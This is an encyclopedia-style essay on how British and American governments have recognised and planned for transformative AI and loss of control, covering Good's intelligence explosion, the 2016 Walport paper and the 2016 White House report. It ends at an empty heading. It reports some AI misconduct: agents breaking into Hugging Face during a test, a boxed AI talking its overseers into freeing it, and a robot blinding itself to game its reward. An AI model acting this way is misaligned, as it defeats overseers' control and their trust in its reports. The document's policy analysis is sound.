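# Government preparedness for transformative AI: how states have recognised, assessed and planned for the risk

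## What governments would be preparing for, and what preparing means

Government preparedness for transformative AI is a state's ability to foresee, notice and respond to artificial intelligence powerful enough to change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Much of it is ordinary civil-service work, such as risk registers, testing laboratories, emergency plans and statutes. The distinctive worry is that people may build machines more capable than themselves and then lose control of them. British and American officials have written about that possibility since 2016, and Britain founded a public institute to study advanced AI in 2023. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies, according to the Associated Press (2026).

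AI has advanced a long way within a single year. In February 2026 the second International AI Safety Report, whose findings a law blog reprinted as *AI Safety* (2026), judged that AI agents (systems that carry out a job in many steps on their own) could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December 2026 the strongest agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Because "often" is a looser standard than "reliably", comparing the two figures somewhat exaggerates the growth, but the growth is still large. AI systems also do a rising share of the research at the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and so have begun to help make their own successors, a step that theorists have worried about since the 1950s.

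### The basic terms and where they came from

The central idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) argued that once people have designed a good enough machine, they can set it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. In 1965 he gave the argument its standard form, which Vinge (1993) quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine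 would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "seed AI" that makes a smarter version of itself, which does the same in less time, until the whole climb takes weeks or hours. The weak point in the argument is the assumption that each round makes the next one easier. If improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, or if progress has to wait for new chips, the loop slows down. Burnham told the committee that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", which is a claim about when the loop might start, not how fast it would run.

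Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the runaway "the singularity". He meant the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and people's existing models of the world stop working. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first use of the idea in print to a January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine. In 1993 he wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, and none was, so such dates deserve little weight.

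Vinge also argued that progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and feared it, because each advance brings such a great economic and military advantage that a ban only guarantees that someone else gets there first. If he was right, prevention is hopeless. But he also said that people remain free to set the initial conditions, which leaves governments something to prepare.

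*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are worse than individuals at many others, such as holding a conversation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The term spread among AI researchers in the 2000s.

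Transformative AI differs from all of these because it is defined by its effects and could have any design. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, coined this usage for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, to mean AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. He added more concrete tests. One is AI that can do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of its total wages, at about the cost of human labour. Another is AI-based surveillance or weaponry advanced enough to drive such a transition, even though it might be very bad at most things people do. In a later post, Open Philanthropy staff complained that most people misunderstand the definition, perhaps because they have heard so much about a "4th industrial revolution", whereas Karnofsky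 meant a change on the scale of the move to farming.

The term "transformative AI" is useful to governments because ministers have to deal with consequences, and they can plan for an upheaval without first settling whether the AI behind it counts as generally intelligent.

The remaining term, loss of control, refers to the most serious situation, one in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

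### "Super Intelligence" in American official usage

Since September 2026 the US government has used "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. On 22 September President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake and that "superintelligence" was more accurate, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. A week later he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy papers.

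Trump's executive order, printed in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that US law already gave "artificial intelligence". That definition covers roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set, including a spam filter. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) concludes that the order changes the term but not its legal scope. The scope may still change, because Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new statutory definition.

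The looser sense of "superintelligence" changes how American statements should be read. Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". He was talking about AI in general, since in the same speech he praised nations that "adopt superintelligence", and nobody has yet built superintelligence in Bostrom's sense of machines cleverer than people. His refusal therefore applied to AI in general and was not a considered position on such machines.

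Usage varies even within the United States. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found the State and Energy departments mixing "SI" and "AI" on the same pages. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep the old term. The federal AI testing centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has long been known as CAISI. Its website is now headed NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but its recent model evaluations still use the shorter abbreviation. A bill before Congress, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, uses "superintelligence" in yet another sense. It would outlaw systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which is close to what most researchers call AGI.

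Depending on who is speaking, the word can mean nearly any AI, AI about as able as a person, or AI far more able than a person. Readers of US federal documents from after September 2026 should assume the widest meaning unless the context rules it out. AI companies and researchers mostly use something like Bostrom's definition.

### Which risks are singularity-scale

A singularity-scale risk is a risk from very advanced AI that could permanently end human control or human life. Most harms from AI need no such special category. Permanence is the most important part of the definition.

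If AI systems took over half of all paid work within five years, the change would be transformative by Karnofsky's test, and miserable for many people. It would still fall short of singularity-scale, because people would keep the means to respond. A government could tax the owners of the machines, pay everyone an income or slow the change by law, and voters could remove a government that did none of this. Vinge likewise treated technological unemployment as a symptom of the approaching singularity. Rulers have always needed workers and taxpayers, which gives ordinary people some leverage, and the case is harder if AI ends that need. Vinge repeats a quip of the engineer Eric Drexler's, made about nanotechnology, that governments might "simply decide that they no longer need citizens". Rule by a few people over everyone else would still be human control, however bad. Job loss becomes singularity-scale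 only if the machines that took the work end up making decisions that nobody can reverse.

An AI-assisted cyberattack can do serious damage and still be an ordinary emergency. Burnham disclosed in the same hearing that the attack which had hobbled the Department for Work and Pensions, Britain's welfare ministry, was "enabled using AI tools". The government took some services offline, and the authorities had not yet established who was responsible. If people chose the target and used AI as a tool, they kept control of it, and engineers can restore the systems. Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, point out that AI shortens every step from scouting a target to writing the code that exploits it, and that a limited breach can cascade through connected infrastructure. These effects make attacks worse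 but not permanent. An attack comes closer to a loss of human control when the attacker is software, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026.

Whether an AI system that nobody can shut down is a singularity-scale risk also depends on what the system can do. A computer worm that copies itself for years can't be recalled, but it is only a nuisance. In its summary of the International AI Safety Report, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes loss of control as a system operating beyond anyone's control, where regaining control may be costly or even impossible. Loss of control is singularity-scale only if regaining control is impossible, which requires a system capable enough to keep defeating people's attempts to stop it.

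Vinge gave a reason to think such a system could also defeat attempts to contain it in advance. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of your own time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. The thought experiment assumes an enormous gap in speed and masters who act on what the prisoner tells them. People who consult AI systems all day come worryingly close to meeting the second condition.

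People disagree about whether anyone will build such a machine. Reddie, Stephenson and Lim describe three camps: people who think current AI is mostly hype, people who expect systems beyond human control, and people who see a powerful but "normal" technology that institutions will absorb over decades. They suggest asking each camp what evidence would change its mind, and whether that evidence would arrive in time to act. In 2025, Jim Mitre of the think tank RAND and a colleague argued that AGI might come in a few years or never, but that its consequences would be so great that the US government should prepare anyway. In Mitre's view, the government was "not well prepared".

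### Six parts of preparedness

Preparedness has six separate parts. Recognition is an official body's acknowledgement, to some degree, that a risk exists. Assessment is a formal judgement of how likely and how severe the risk is, made so that ministers can rank it against others. Monitoring is a government's continuing ability to find out what AI systems can do and what has gone wrong with them. An emergency plan is a written and rehearsed plan for who will make which decisions if the risk materialises. Legal power is the authority to compel action, such as ordering a company to switch off a system. Preventive rules bind developers before anything has gone wrong.

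A town on a river shows how easily a government can have some parts of preparedness and lack others. Everyone in the town knows that the river floods, because the old high-water marks are on the church wall, but nobody has worked out how often a flood will reach the school. The council hires an engineer, who puts the chance at one in fifty each year. There is still no gauge upstream, so the next flood arrives without warning. The council installs a gauge, which sends a warning at three one morning to an office where nobody is on duty. The council writes a plan and practises it every spring. The plan relies on flooding a farmer's field to spare the town, but the farmer refuses, and the council finds that it has no power to insist. Parliament grants the power. Meanwhile, builders keep putting up houses on the flood plain, because no rule forbids it.

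A state can develop these parts in a different order. In a pandemic, for example, a health minister may be able to use a century-old quarantine law against a virus that no risk register listed, so the state has the legal power to act without having assessed the risk. Work on one part also counts for little towards another.

AI already provides examples of these gaps. Burnham told MPs that the AI Security Institute (AISI) believes, without being certain, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them. That recognises the risk, but ministers cannot tell from it how the danger ranks against a pandemic. The American testing centre monitors AI through voluntary agreements with developers and has no power to compel them. NIST lists the centre's focus as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and does not mention loss of control. The Associated Press puts the centre's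 budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

Monitoring an AI laboratory is harder than monitoring the river in the flood story. The council can put its gauge wherever it likes, but the best evidence about a frontier model is held by a private company, which usually knows more about the model than any official does. Knowledge within government is also split. Mitre observed that the technologists warning about AI lack expertise in national security, and that many security officials do not know where the technology may be heading.

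Reddie, Stephenson and Lim propose that governments track a small set of indicators, such as how long AI systems can work unaided and how much they contribute to AI research, and tie each indicator to a decision. A government might specify in advance that once agents can run a month-long research project alone, a named minister must decide within a week whether to call in the developers. Many warning systems lack this link between monitoring and planning, so officials can watch an indicator rise for years without anyone having to act.

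### Preparedness is not "AI readiness"

Governments also often discuss AI readiness, which differs from preparedness despite the similar name. Indices of AI readiness rank countries by how well placed they are to use the technology, based on workforce skills, the supply of data and computing power, and the number of public services that run on AI. A country could rank first without having an emergency plan. The US government's AI portal, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, is about readiness in this sense. It describes a race for global dominance and the advantages that go to whoever has the largest "SI ecosystem".

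Legislators sometimes put readiness and preparedness measures in one bill. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a draft that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published in June 2026. For readiness, the draft would have Congress's auditors measure how far federal agencies have adopted AI. For preparedness, it would authorise $100 million a year for the testing centre and require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the government.

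Adopting AI and preparing for its risks can support each other. Mitre wanted military cyber operators to work with the newest models, since people who use a system every day learn what it can do before reports reach their superiors. But adoption also exposes governments to more harm from attacks. A welfare ministry that runs on paper is slow to pay benefits, but hackers cannot take it offline.

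## The UK Chief Scientist's 2016 report

On 9 November 2016 the British government published *Artificial intelligence*, a twenty-page paper by its Chief Scientific Adviser, Sir Mark Walport, from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the adviser. Walport did not raise the possibility that people might lose control of very capable machines, though one would expect to find it in this paper if officials had recognised it by then. How much the omission matters depends on what he had set out to write and on what his office already knew, which was more than a reader of the paper would guess.

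### Where the paper came from

The paper grew out of a February 2016 seminar on the legal and ethical side of using AI, held at the British Academy, the national body for the humanities and social sciences. Walport chaired the seminar with Mark Sedwill, then the senior civil servant at the Home Office. In the paper, Walport added the views of other scientists and lawyers, kept technical detail to a minimum and said he hoped the result would serve as an introduction. He discussed what AI is and how people were using it, what it might do for productivity, and how best to manage the ethical and legal risks of its use.

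In the foreword, Matt Hancock, the minister for digital and culture, placed the country in the "foothills of a new technological revolution" and said AI could be as transformative, within the lifetimes of people then living, as the steam-powered economy of the 19th century. Taken literally, that is transformative AI by the standard Karnofsky used in the same year. But Hancock's comparison reads more as encouragement than as a forecast, because the chapter on jobs describes a much smaller change. Walport compared an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte, that automation would affect 35% of British jobs over ten to twenty years, with an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that only 10% were at risk. He thought new industries might make up for the losses, and cited a projection that Britain would have about a fifth more programmers in 2022 than in 2012. He proposed retraining,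 the usual government response to disruption on that scale.

Walport's choice of words narrowed the subject further. He noted that different disciplines used "machine learning" and "machine intelligence" for related but distinct ideas, and he chose "artificial intelligence" as an umbrella term to avoid getting lost in an academic argument. He used it to cover statistical techniques that find patterns in data and make predictions from them. His examples were spam filters, film recommendations, motorways that adjust to traffic and a program that identifies the calls of right whales. A machine that can do whatever a person can has no obvious place in that list. He also wrote that he was looking ahead to a time when machine learning would be "more widespread", which describes how many people would use it, not how capable it would become.

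### Freedoms, accountability and a list of options

Walport saw two broad areas of difficulty. The first was individual freedom, including privacy and consent. A program can use public data, such as the online behaviour of a person's friends, to work out private facts that the person never agreed to share. It can also inherit prejudice. His example was a university that trains a program on its past admissions decisions, and so teaches it any biases the admissions tutors had.

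The second area was accountability. When a professional harms someone, a court can ask whether a reasonable colleague would have done the same. Walport doubted that this test would work for algorithms, because a program modelled on existing professional practice might pass it by default. Sometimes nobody could tell that anything had gone wrong. Publishing the code would help less than people hoped. It would not prove that the program made a particular decision or that it behaves in the world as its programmers expect, and it would allow people to game the system.

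Walport then listed measures that other people had proposed, which would apply to the university roughly as follows. Certification would license the programmer, much as a professional body charters an engineer, and a code of conduct would govern how the university used the program. An ethical review board would weigh the program's likely harms and benefits, and auditors would check its workings by an agreed method. An ombudsman would support a rejected applicant who wanted to challenge the result, and clear rules on liability would settle who paid if she was right. Walport said that all of these measures deserved further consideration, but added, "None of these are currently suggested as government policy." The paper therefore did not commit ministers to any of them, even for the harms it described.

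A few passages come close to the problem of control. Walport promised that government decisions would always have a "human in the loop", but explained why this might not be an effective safeguard. An official who never questions the machine's advice provides no oversight, and one who overrules it will look reckless if things turn out badly. He observed that with deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI, people cannot follow how the system reached its answer. He also expected that monitoring such systems would require similar software, which raised the question of who would check that software. Researchers who worry about loss of control start from much the same observations, but also ask what happens when the system is cleverer than its overseer, a question Walport did not address.

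### What is missing, and why

The main text does not mention artificial general intelligence, superintelligence, a singularity or human extinction, and Walport does not consider a system that resists correction. He wrote that AI could "complement or exceed our own abilities", but his example was positive. Lee Sedol, the Go champion whom DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten that March, had won every game he played afterwards, apparently because he had learned from the machine. The possible danger was already being discussed publicly. Business Insider's *UK chief scientist*, a news story on the paper's release, cited warnings by Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking that highly intelligent machines could threaten humanity.

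Two annexes largely explain why the report left out general AI. In the first, Walport wrote that the report was meant to look three to five years ahead, so to about 2021 at the latest, and to feed its findings into a wider government discussion about data. Judged on that horizon, the omission was right, since nobody had built general AI by 2021. But a horizon that short would also have excluded a danger with a one-in-ten chance of arriving within fifteen years, which is about what some experts were then telling Parliament.

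According to the same annex, the meetings behind the paper were held to understand the legal and ethical problems of machine learning "by government" and to identify what government could do about them. This brief concerned officials' handling of citizens' data, but Walport widened the paper because the experts at the meetings felt that ministers also had to consider the safe use of AI in wider society. He might have widened it again if someone there had pressed the long-term question.

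The second annex lists the people and groups he consulted. He drew on a British Academy roundtable of technologists, scientists and legal scholars, a closed workshop at the innovation charity Nesta, and an evidence session for the Royal Society's study of machine learning. He also spoke to two campaigners for digital democracy, a researcher at University College London, Microsoft's machine intelligence group, Cambridge's computer laboratory and the government's digital staff. The list does not include the two British institutes that were studying catastrophic risks from AI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

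### What MPs heard in the same year

Both institutes were giving evidence to Parliament at the time. The Commons Science and Technology Committee, whose duties include scrutinising GO-Science, opened an inquiry in March 2016. According to its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), it did so because the government had been unable to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee received 67 written submissions and questioned twelve witnesses. One of the submissions was *The Future of Artificial Intelligence – the Long View*, by Huw Price, co-founder of the Cambridge centre.

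The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), a transcript of its 24 May hearing, records the disagreement. Nick Jennings, speaking for the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, told MPs that general AI was "an extremely long way away". The Labour MP Jim Dowd asked whether the public feared that autonomous systems would become something "we may not be able to control". Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, called such fears understandable and cited the accident rates of driverless cars in California in response. At the end of the first panel, the committee's chair, Nicola Blackwood, steered the discussion back from what she called the "apocalyptic abyss".

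Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, who spoke next, said that across several surveys the average expert saw an even chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of its arriving in the 2020s. He acknowledged that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it. He argued that with most technologies it is better to wait before studying how to make them safe, because the work is easier once there is something to test, but that AI was an exception because its effects might be so extreme. Reasonable people disagreed about how hard it would be to make machines act in line with human interests, he said, and he did not want the government to assume that it was easy.

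His requests were modest. He advised legislators not to attempt final answers, but to write rules for current systems that would still work if the systems became far more powerful, because such arrangements tend to last. The Future of Humanity Institute summarised his advice as a warning against policies that silently assume an upper limit to what AI will be able to do. He also wanted public support for research, or studies inside government. When an MP asked whether AI needed its own ethics council, he replied that the council then planned for data science was probably the right foundation for the time being.

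The committee published its report on 12 October, four weeks before Walport's paper. It gave general AI one paragraph, which noted disagreement over whether it was possible and quoted a warning from Hawking and three colleagues that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever". In a section on safety and control, the committee described work by DeepMind and Oxford researchers on a simple version of the shutdown problem. They were developing a "kill switch", meaning code that lets people interrupt a system repeatedly without the system learning to prevent it. The committee left all of this out of its conclusions, which listed the issues as verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety. According to WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), Tania Mathias, the interim chair, told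 the press that AI had some way to go before it resembled *Star Wars*.

### The Commission that nobody set up

The committee thought it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" and asked for a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, housed at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. Lawyers, philosophers, engineers and members of the public would sit on the commission, which would establish principles for AI and advise ministers on any regulation needed to set "limits to its progression". Here the committee went further than Walport's paper, accepting that a government might one day want to hold the technology back.

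The idea of a standing commission came from several sources. Geoff Mulgan, Nesta's chief executive, had proposed a Machine Intelligence Commission in February 2016, with powers like those of the defunct Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. The committee quoted his complaint that "it's currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done". The Oxford and Cambridge institutes, with two allied groups, asked for a commission modelled on Baroness Warnock's inquiry of the early 1980s into the ethics of IVF, which led to a permanent regulator of embryo research. Walport also admired the Warnock inquiry and cited it as an example of how to win public trust. But the options he listed did not include a standing commission, although Nesta had hosted one of his workshops.

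The Turing Institute wrote to the committee on 21 October, nine days after the report appeared, to offer itself for a leading role, according to Tech Monitor. In December an MP asked the business department to assess how far an October White House report, which did discuss superintelligence, applied to Britain. The answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), cited work that the Royal Society and the British Academy were doing on machine learning and data governance. The government did not formally reply to the committee until 16 January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. In a Royal Society statement (2017), Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, who co-chaired the academies' data governance project, welcomed the reply's "signal" that ministers would draw on expertise to find the best principles and the soundest regulation.

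The government thus routinely referred questions about AI governance to the academies. Walport had done the same, writing that their study should offer "the clearest indication of the right way forward". But the study was about data, and Leyser and Richardson illustrated its importance with smart meters, phones and toys. Officials who referred AI governance to the academies were therefore handing over a question about personal information, and it remained, in Mulgan's phrase, no one's job to deal with the possibility of losing control of AI.

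The government never set up the Commission. Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti published an independent review of AI for the government in October 2017, and an industrial strategy followed in November. By mid-2018 ministers were relying on a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an Office for Artificial Intelligence and an AI Council to make Britain a global leader in AI, according to WiredGov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018). The Centre came closest to what MPs had asked for, though, as its name suggests, it focused on data and was partly meant to promote innovation. In November 2018 a minister told the House of Lords that the government had announced who would chair the AI Council but had not yet set up the council, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018).

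### What the same office had published in 2014

GO-Science knew about the long-term risk from its own earlier work, independently of Parliament. Walport's first annual report, in November 2014, was about innovation and risk, and his office published a companion volume of evidence. In its tenth chapter, *Managing existential risk from emerging technologies*, the Oxford researchers Beckstead and Ord (2014) defined an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The two technologies they discussed at length were engineered pathogens and AI.

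They first explained why they worried more about technology than about asteroids. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been one in 500 per century, they would have had less than a 2% chance of surviving this long, so the natural risk is probably lower than that. There is no comparable record for human-made dangers, which date only from the atomic bomb. The little evidence there is suggests a higher risk, since President Kennedy later put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

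They compared two pieces of evidence on AI. Vincent Müller and Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers when machines would carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer gave a 10% chance by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050, and respondents put the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome for humanity at 8%. By contrast, about twenty leading researchers who met in 2009 under the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence came away sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control.

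Beckstead and Ord did not fully trust either source. Only 29 of the 100 people surveyed had replied, and experts in building AI are not experts in forecasting its effects on society. The 2009 panel had given no reasons for its scepticism and had invited nobody who disagreed. Beckstead and Ord concluded that they could not rule out a genuine risk, which justified deeper investigation and a place for long-term AI risk in the government's horizon-scanning, the routine work of looking for distant threats. Vinge had doubted that governments could prevent anything, but Beckstead and Ord were asking officials for only a small commitment.

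Their chapter carried a notice that contributors' views were not government policy. But in the annual report itself, *Innovation*, Walport and Craig (2014) said that the chapters supplied the evidence for Walport's recommendations, and they responded to this chapter directly. They warned readers about the "Pandora's box" argument, that a new technology might set off unforeseen consequences which threaten the human race. They agreed that governments must "constantly scan the horizon" for high-impact events about which there is little evidence. They ended the discussion by saying that Pandora's box had been open since the earliest humans discovered fire. None of the report's highlighted recommendations concerned existential risk.

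The remark about fire is a weak argument, because human survival after fire and stone tools is evidence only about those technologies, and the chapter's point was that some new technologies might not allow people to learn from mistakes. The report contains a better reason for Walport's caution. Walport and Craig held that it makes no sense to ask whether a technology is good or bad in itself, and that the useful questions are specific ones. For a genetically modified organism, these are which gene, in which organism and for what purpose. Applied to AI, this rule leads to exactly the topics of the 2016 paper, such as profiling, admissions and advice to officials. The rule works well for a spam filter but much less well for a machine that is dangerous because it can be put to almost any purpose.

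### Did Walport miss the risk?

The Chief Scientific Adviser must have known about the danger from superintelligence, because his own annual report had cited Beckstead and Ord. The 2016 paper dealt with the short term and mostly with data, not with superintelligence, so it is not evidence that he had considered the danger and rejected it.

The fairer criticism is of the paper's terms of reference, which GO-Science chose. In 2014 it had published a request to include long-term AI risk in horizon-scanning, and Walport had accepted the general principle. The 2016 paper did not do this or refer readers to any work that did. GO-Science wrote about such risks in 2023, after systems like ChatGPT had made them hard to ignore.

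Neither the 2014 report nor the 2016 paper assesses the danger from general AI. Giving it a low priority would have been defensible. In 2014 Ebola was spreading in West Africa, and the AI danger was supported by 29 questionnaires and disputed by a panel of leading researchers. Most of the scientists who spoke to MPs in 2016 thought general AI remote. A sensible adviser might have looked into the danger and ranked it near the bottom of the list, but an assessment would have given reasons that later officials could check as the technology improved. Adding a few pages with a longer horizon would have taken little work, and Walport was one of the few people in government who could have asked for them.

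## The 2016 White House argument that superintelligence needs no policy of its own

On 12 October 2016, the day the Commons committee published its report on robotics, the White House released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The report covered what Walport left out, discussing the singularity by name and explaining why it should hardly affect what the government did. Readers can now check how well those reasons have held up.

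The council coordinates science policy across the federal government. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, co-chaired the subcommittee that developed the report. The subcommittee had members from twenty departments and agencies, including the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Security Agency. The White House science office held five public workshops and collected 161 written responses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI safe, published extracts from the responses in a post titled *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. The respondents included Bostrom for the Oxford institute and Price from Cambridge, neither of whom Walport had consulted.

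### The argument

The committee distinguished Narrow AI, which does one kind of job such as translation or driving, from General AI, its term for AGI, and saw a "broad chasm" between the two. It then set out Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, without naming him. In the worst version, people would end up "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The committee added in a footnote that such explosive growth was far from certain and might not be possible.

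The committee concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent General AI "should have little impact on current policy". It wrote that the policies the government should adopt in the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether the fears were right or wrong. It acknowledged that prudence called for some attention to the possibility that they were right.

The committee argued that General AI is at least decades away and that, until it is close, the right policies are almost the same whether or not the fears about superintelligence are justified. It also argued that the best way to build the capacity to deal with the extreme risks later is to work on today's security, privacy and safety problems, along with some research on longer-term ones. Its conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that the government will see from milestones that General AI is approaching early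 enough to change its policy.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about policies, which is that the same near-term policies are right whether or not superintelligence is a real danger. Whether the danger is real still matters, because some measures are needed only if it is. The White House was in effect saying that those measures would not be needed for a long time, so the question could wait, but that follows only if its other claims are true.

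### Is General AI decades away?

In their cover letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match humans' broad intelligence within 20 years, or by late 2036. The committee also cited the Müller and Bostrom survey that Beckstead and Ord had used, in which half of the respondents thought human-level General AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. Anyone who agreed with both the letter and those respondents would have to place nearly all of that probability between late 2036 and 2040.

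The committee discounted such predictions mainly because of their poor track record. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, and it took 40 years. A review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most forecasters expected General AI in about 20 years, whenever they were writing. This is a good reason to distrust confident optimists. But the committee also cited a review in which technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than coin-flips, and that finding applies equally to a forecast that something will not happen for 20 years.

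Within weeks, HuffPost's *The Future And Artificial Intelligence* identified the argument's weakness as its assumption that the long-term concerns really were long-term, rather than its logic.

Half of the 20 years have now passed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that people might soon be able to build a system smart enough to develop its own successor. In November 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also might not. Neither is a neutral source, since Clark's company profits from such expectations and Mowshowitz has worried about AI for years.

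However, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, reported in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that his team had tested models released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which includes whether an agent succeeds at the same task every time, rose by only five or ten percentage points. A system with that flaw does not match a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The White House forecast for 2036 has therefore not failed yet, but "very unlikely" was much too strong.

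### Would the same policies do?

In 2016 the claim that superintelligence called for the same policies as existing AI was close to true. The committee wanted more basic research, better testing, a mature discipline of AI safety engineering and closer monitoring of progress. It also wrote that nobody should deploy a system without justified confidence that it is safe and controllable. All of this makes sense whether the worry is an unsafe driverless car or a machine that outwits its makers.

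Even then, identical lists of policies could call for very different amounts of spending. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the committee recommended a steady increase without setting aside a share for safety. An official who took the risk of extinction seriously would have wanted a large share reserved for it. Bostrom's institute had proposed four "shovel ready" research topics, including an extension of its kill-switch work with DeepMind, so that even a very capable system "can be halted in an emergency".

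Research on how to halt AI systems costs little and is useful whether or not superintelligence needs its own policy. A legal power to halt them is more contentious, though some versions can be justified without invoking superintelligence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, pointed the White House to high-speed trading, where machines decide faster than people can supervise, and suggested that government consider limits on speed and scale. A power to make a company switch off its best model everywhere, including the copies it uses internally, is much harder to defend if AI is just another product, because customers would lose a service they depend on and courts can already deal with faulty products. But if the system might be escaping human control, waiting for a court would be reckless. The ordinary case for such a power is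 stronger than it was in 2016, now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's computers.

Limits on automated AI research are the clearest counterexample to the White House argument. A law could require people to approve each major step when AI systems design their successors. It would needlessly slow a useful technology if the fears about superintelligence are wrong, but if they are right, it would put a human check on the step where Good's intelligence explosion would begin. Work on privacy or driverless cars would not lead a government to pass such a law.

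The committee limited its claim to the near to medium term but did not say how officials would know when it no longer applied. The claim was defensible in 2016, when no AI could do much AI research and a limit would have restrained nobody.

### Does work on today's risks prepare for tomorrow's?

The best support for this claim is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper the committee quoted at length, whose first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. The paper describes a cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for a room free of messes, it might switch off its own vision so that it finds none. If it is told to check with people before throwing things out, it can ask only occasionally, so it must learn to behave well with little supervision. Both problems would be dangerous in a far more capable machine, and engineers can study these small versions without believing in superintelligence.

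Andrew Critch of MIRI wrote to the White House that machine-learning researchers tend to build something and see what happens. That works for current systems, but he thought it was the wrong way to approach a superintelligent one. He wanted researchers to develop theory beforehand and to look for failures as a security expert looks for ways to break in. At one of the workshops, Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, recommended nearly the opposite, which was to draw up a long list of bad outcomes and rule them out with many specialised tests. Moore's method suits a photo-labelling program, but it fails if the system can tell a test from real use or can do harm in a way nobody thought to list.

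So the claim is about half right. Today's problems train the engineers, but they do not train them for an adversary.

### The milestones

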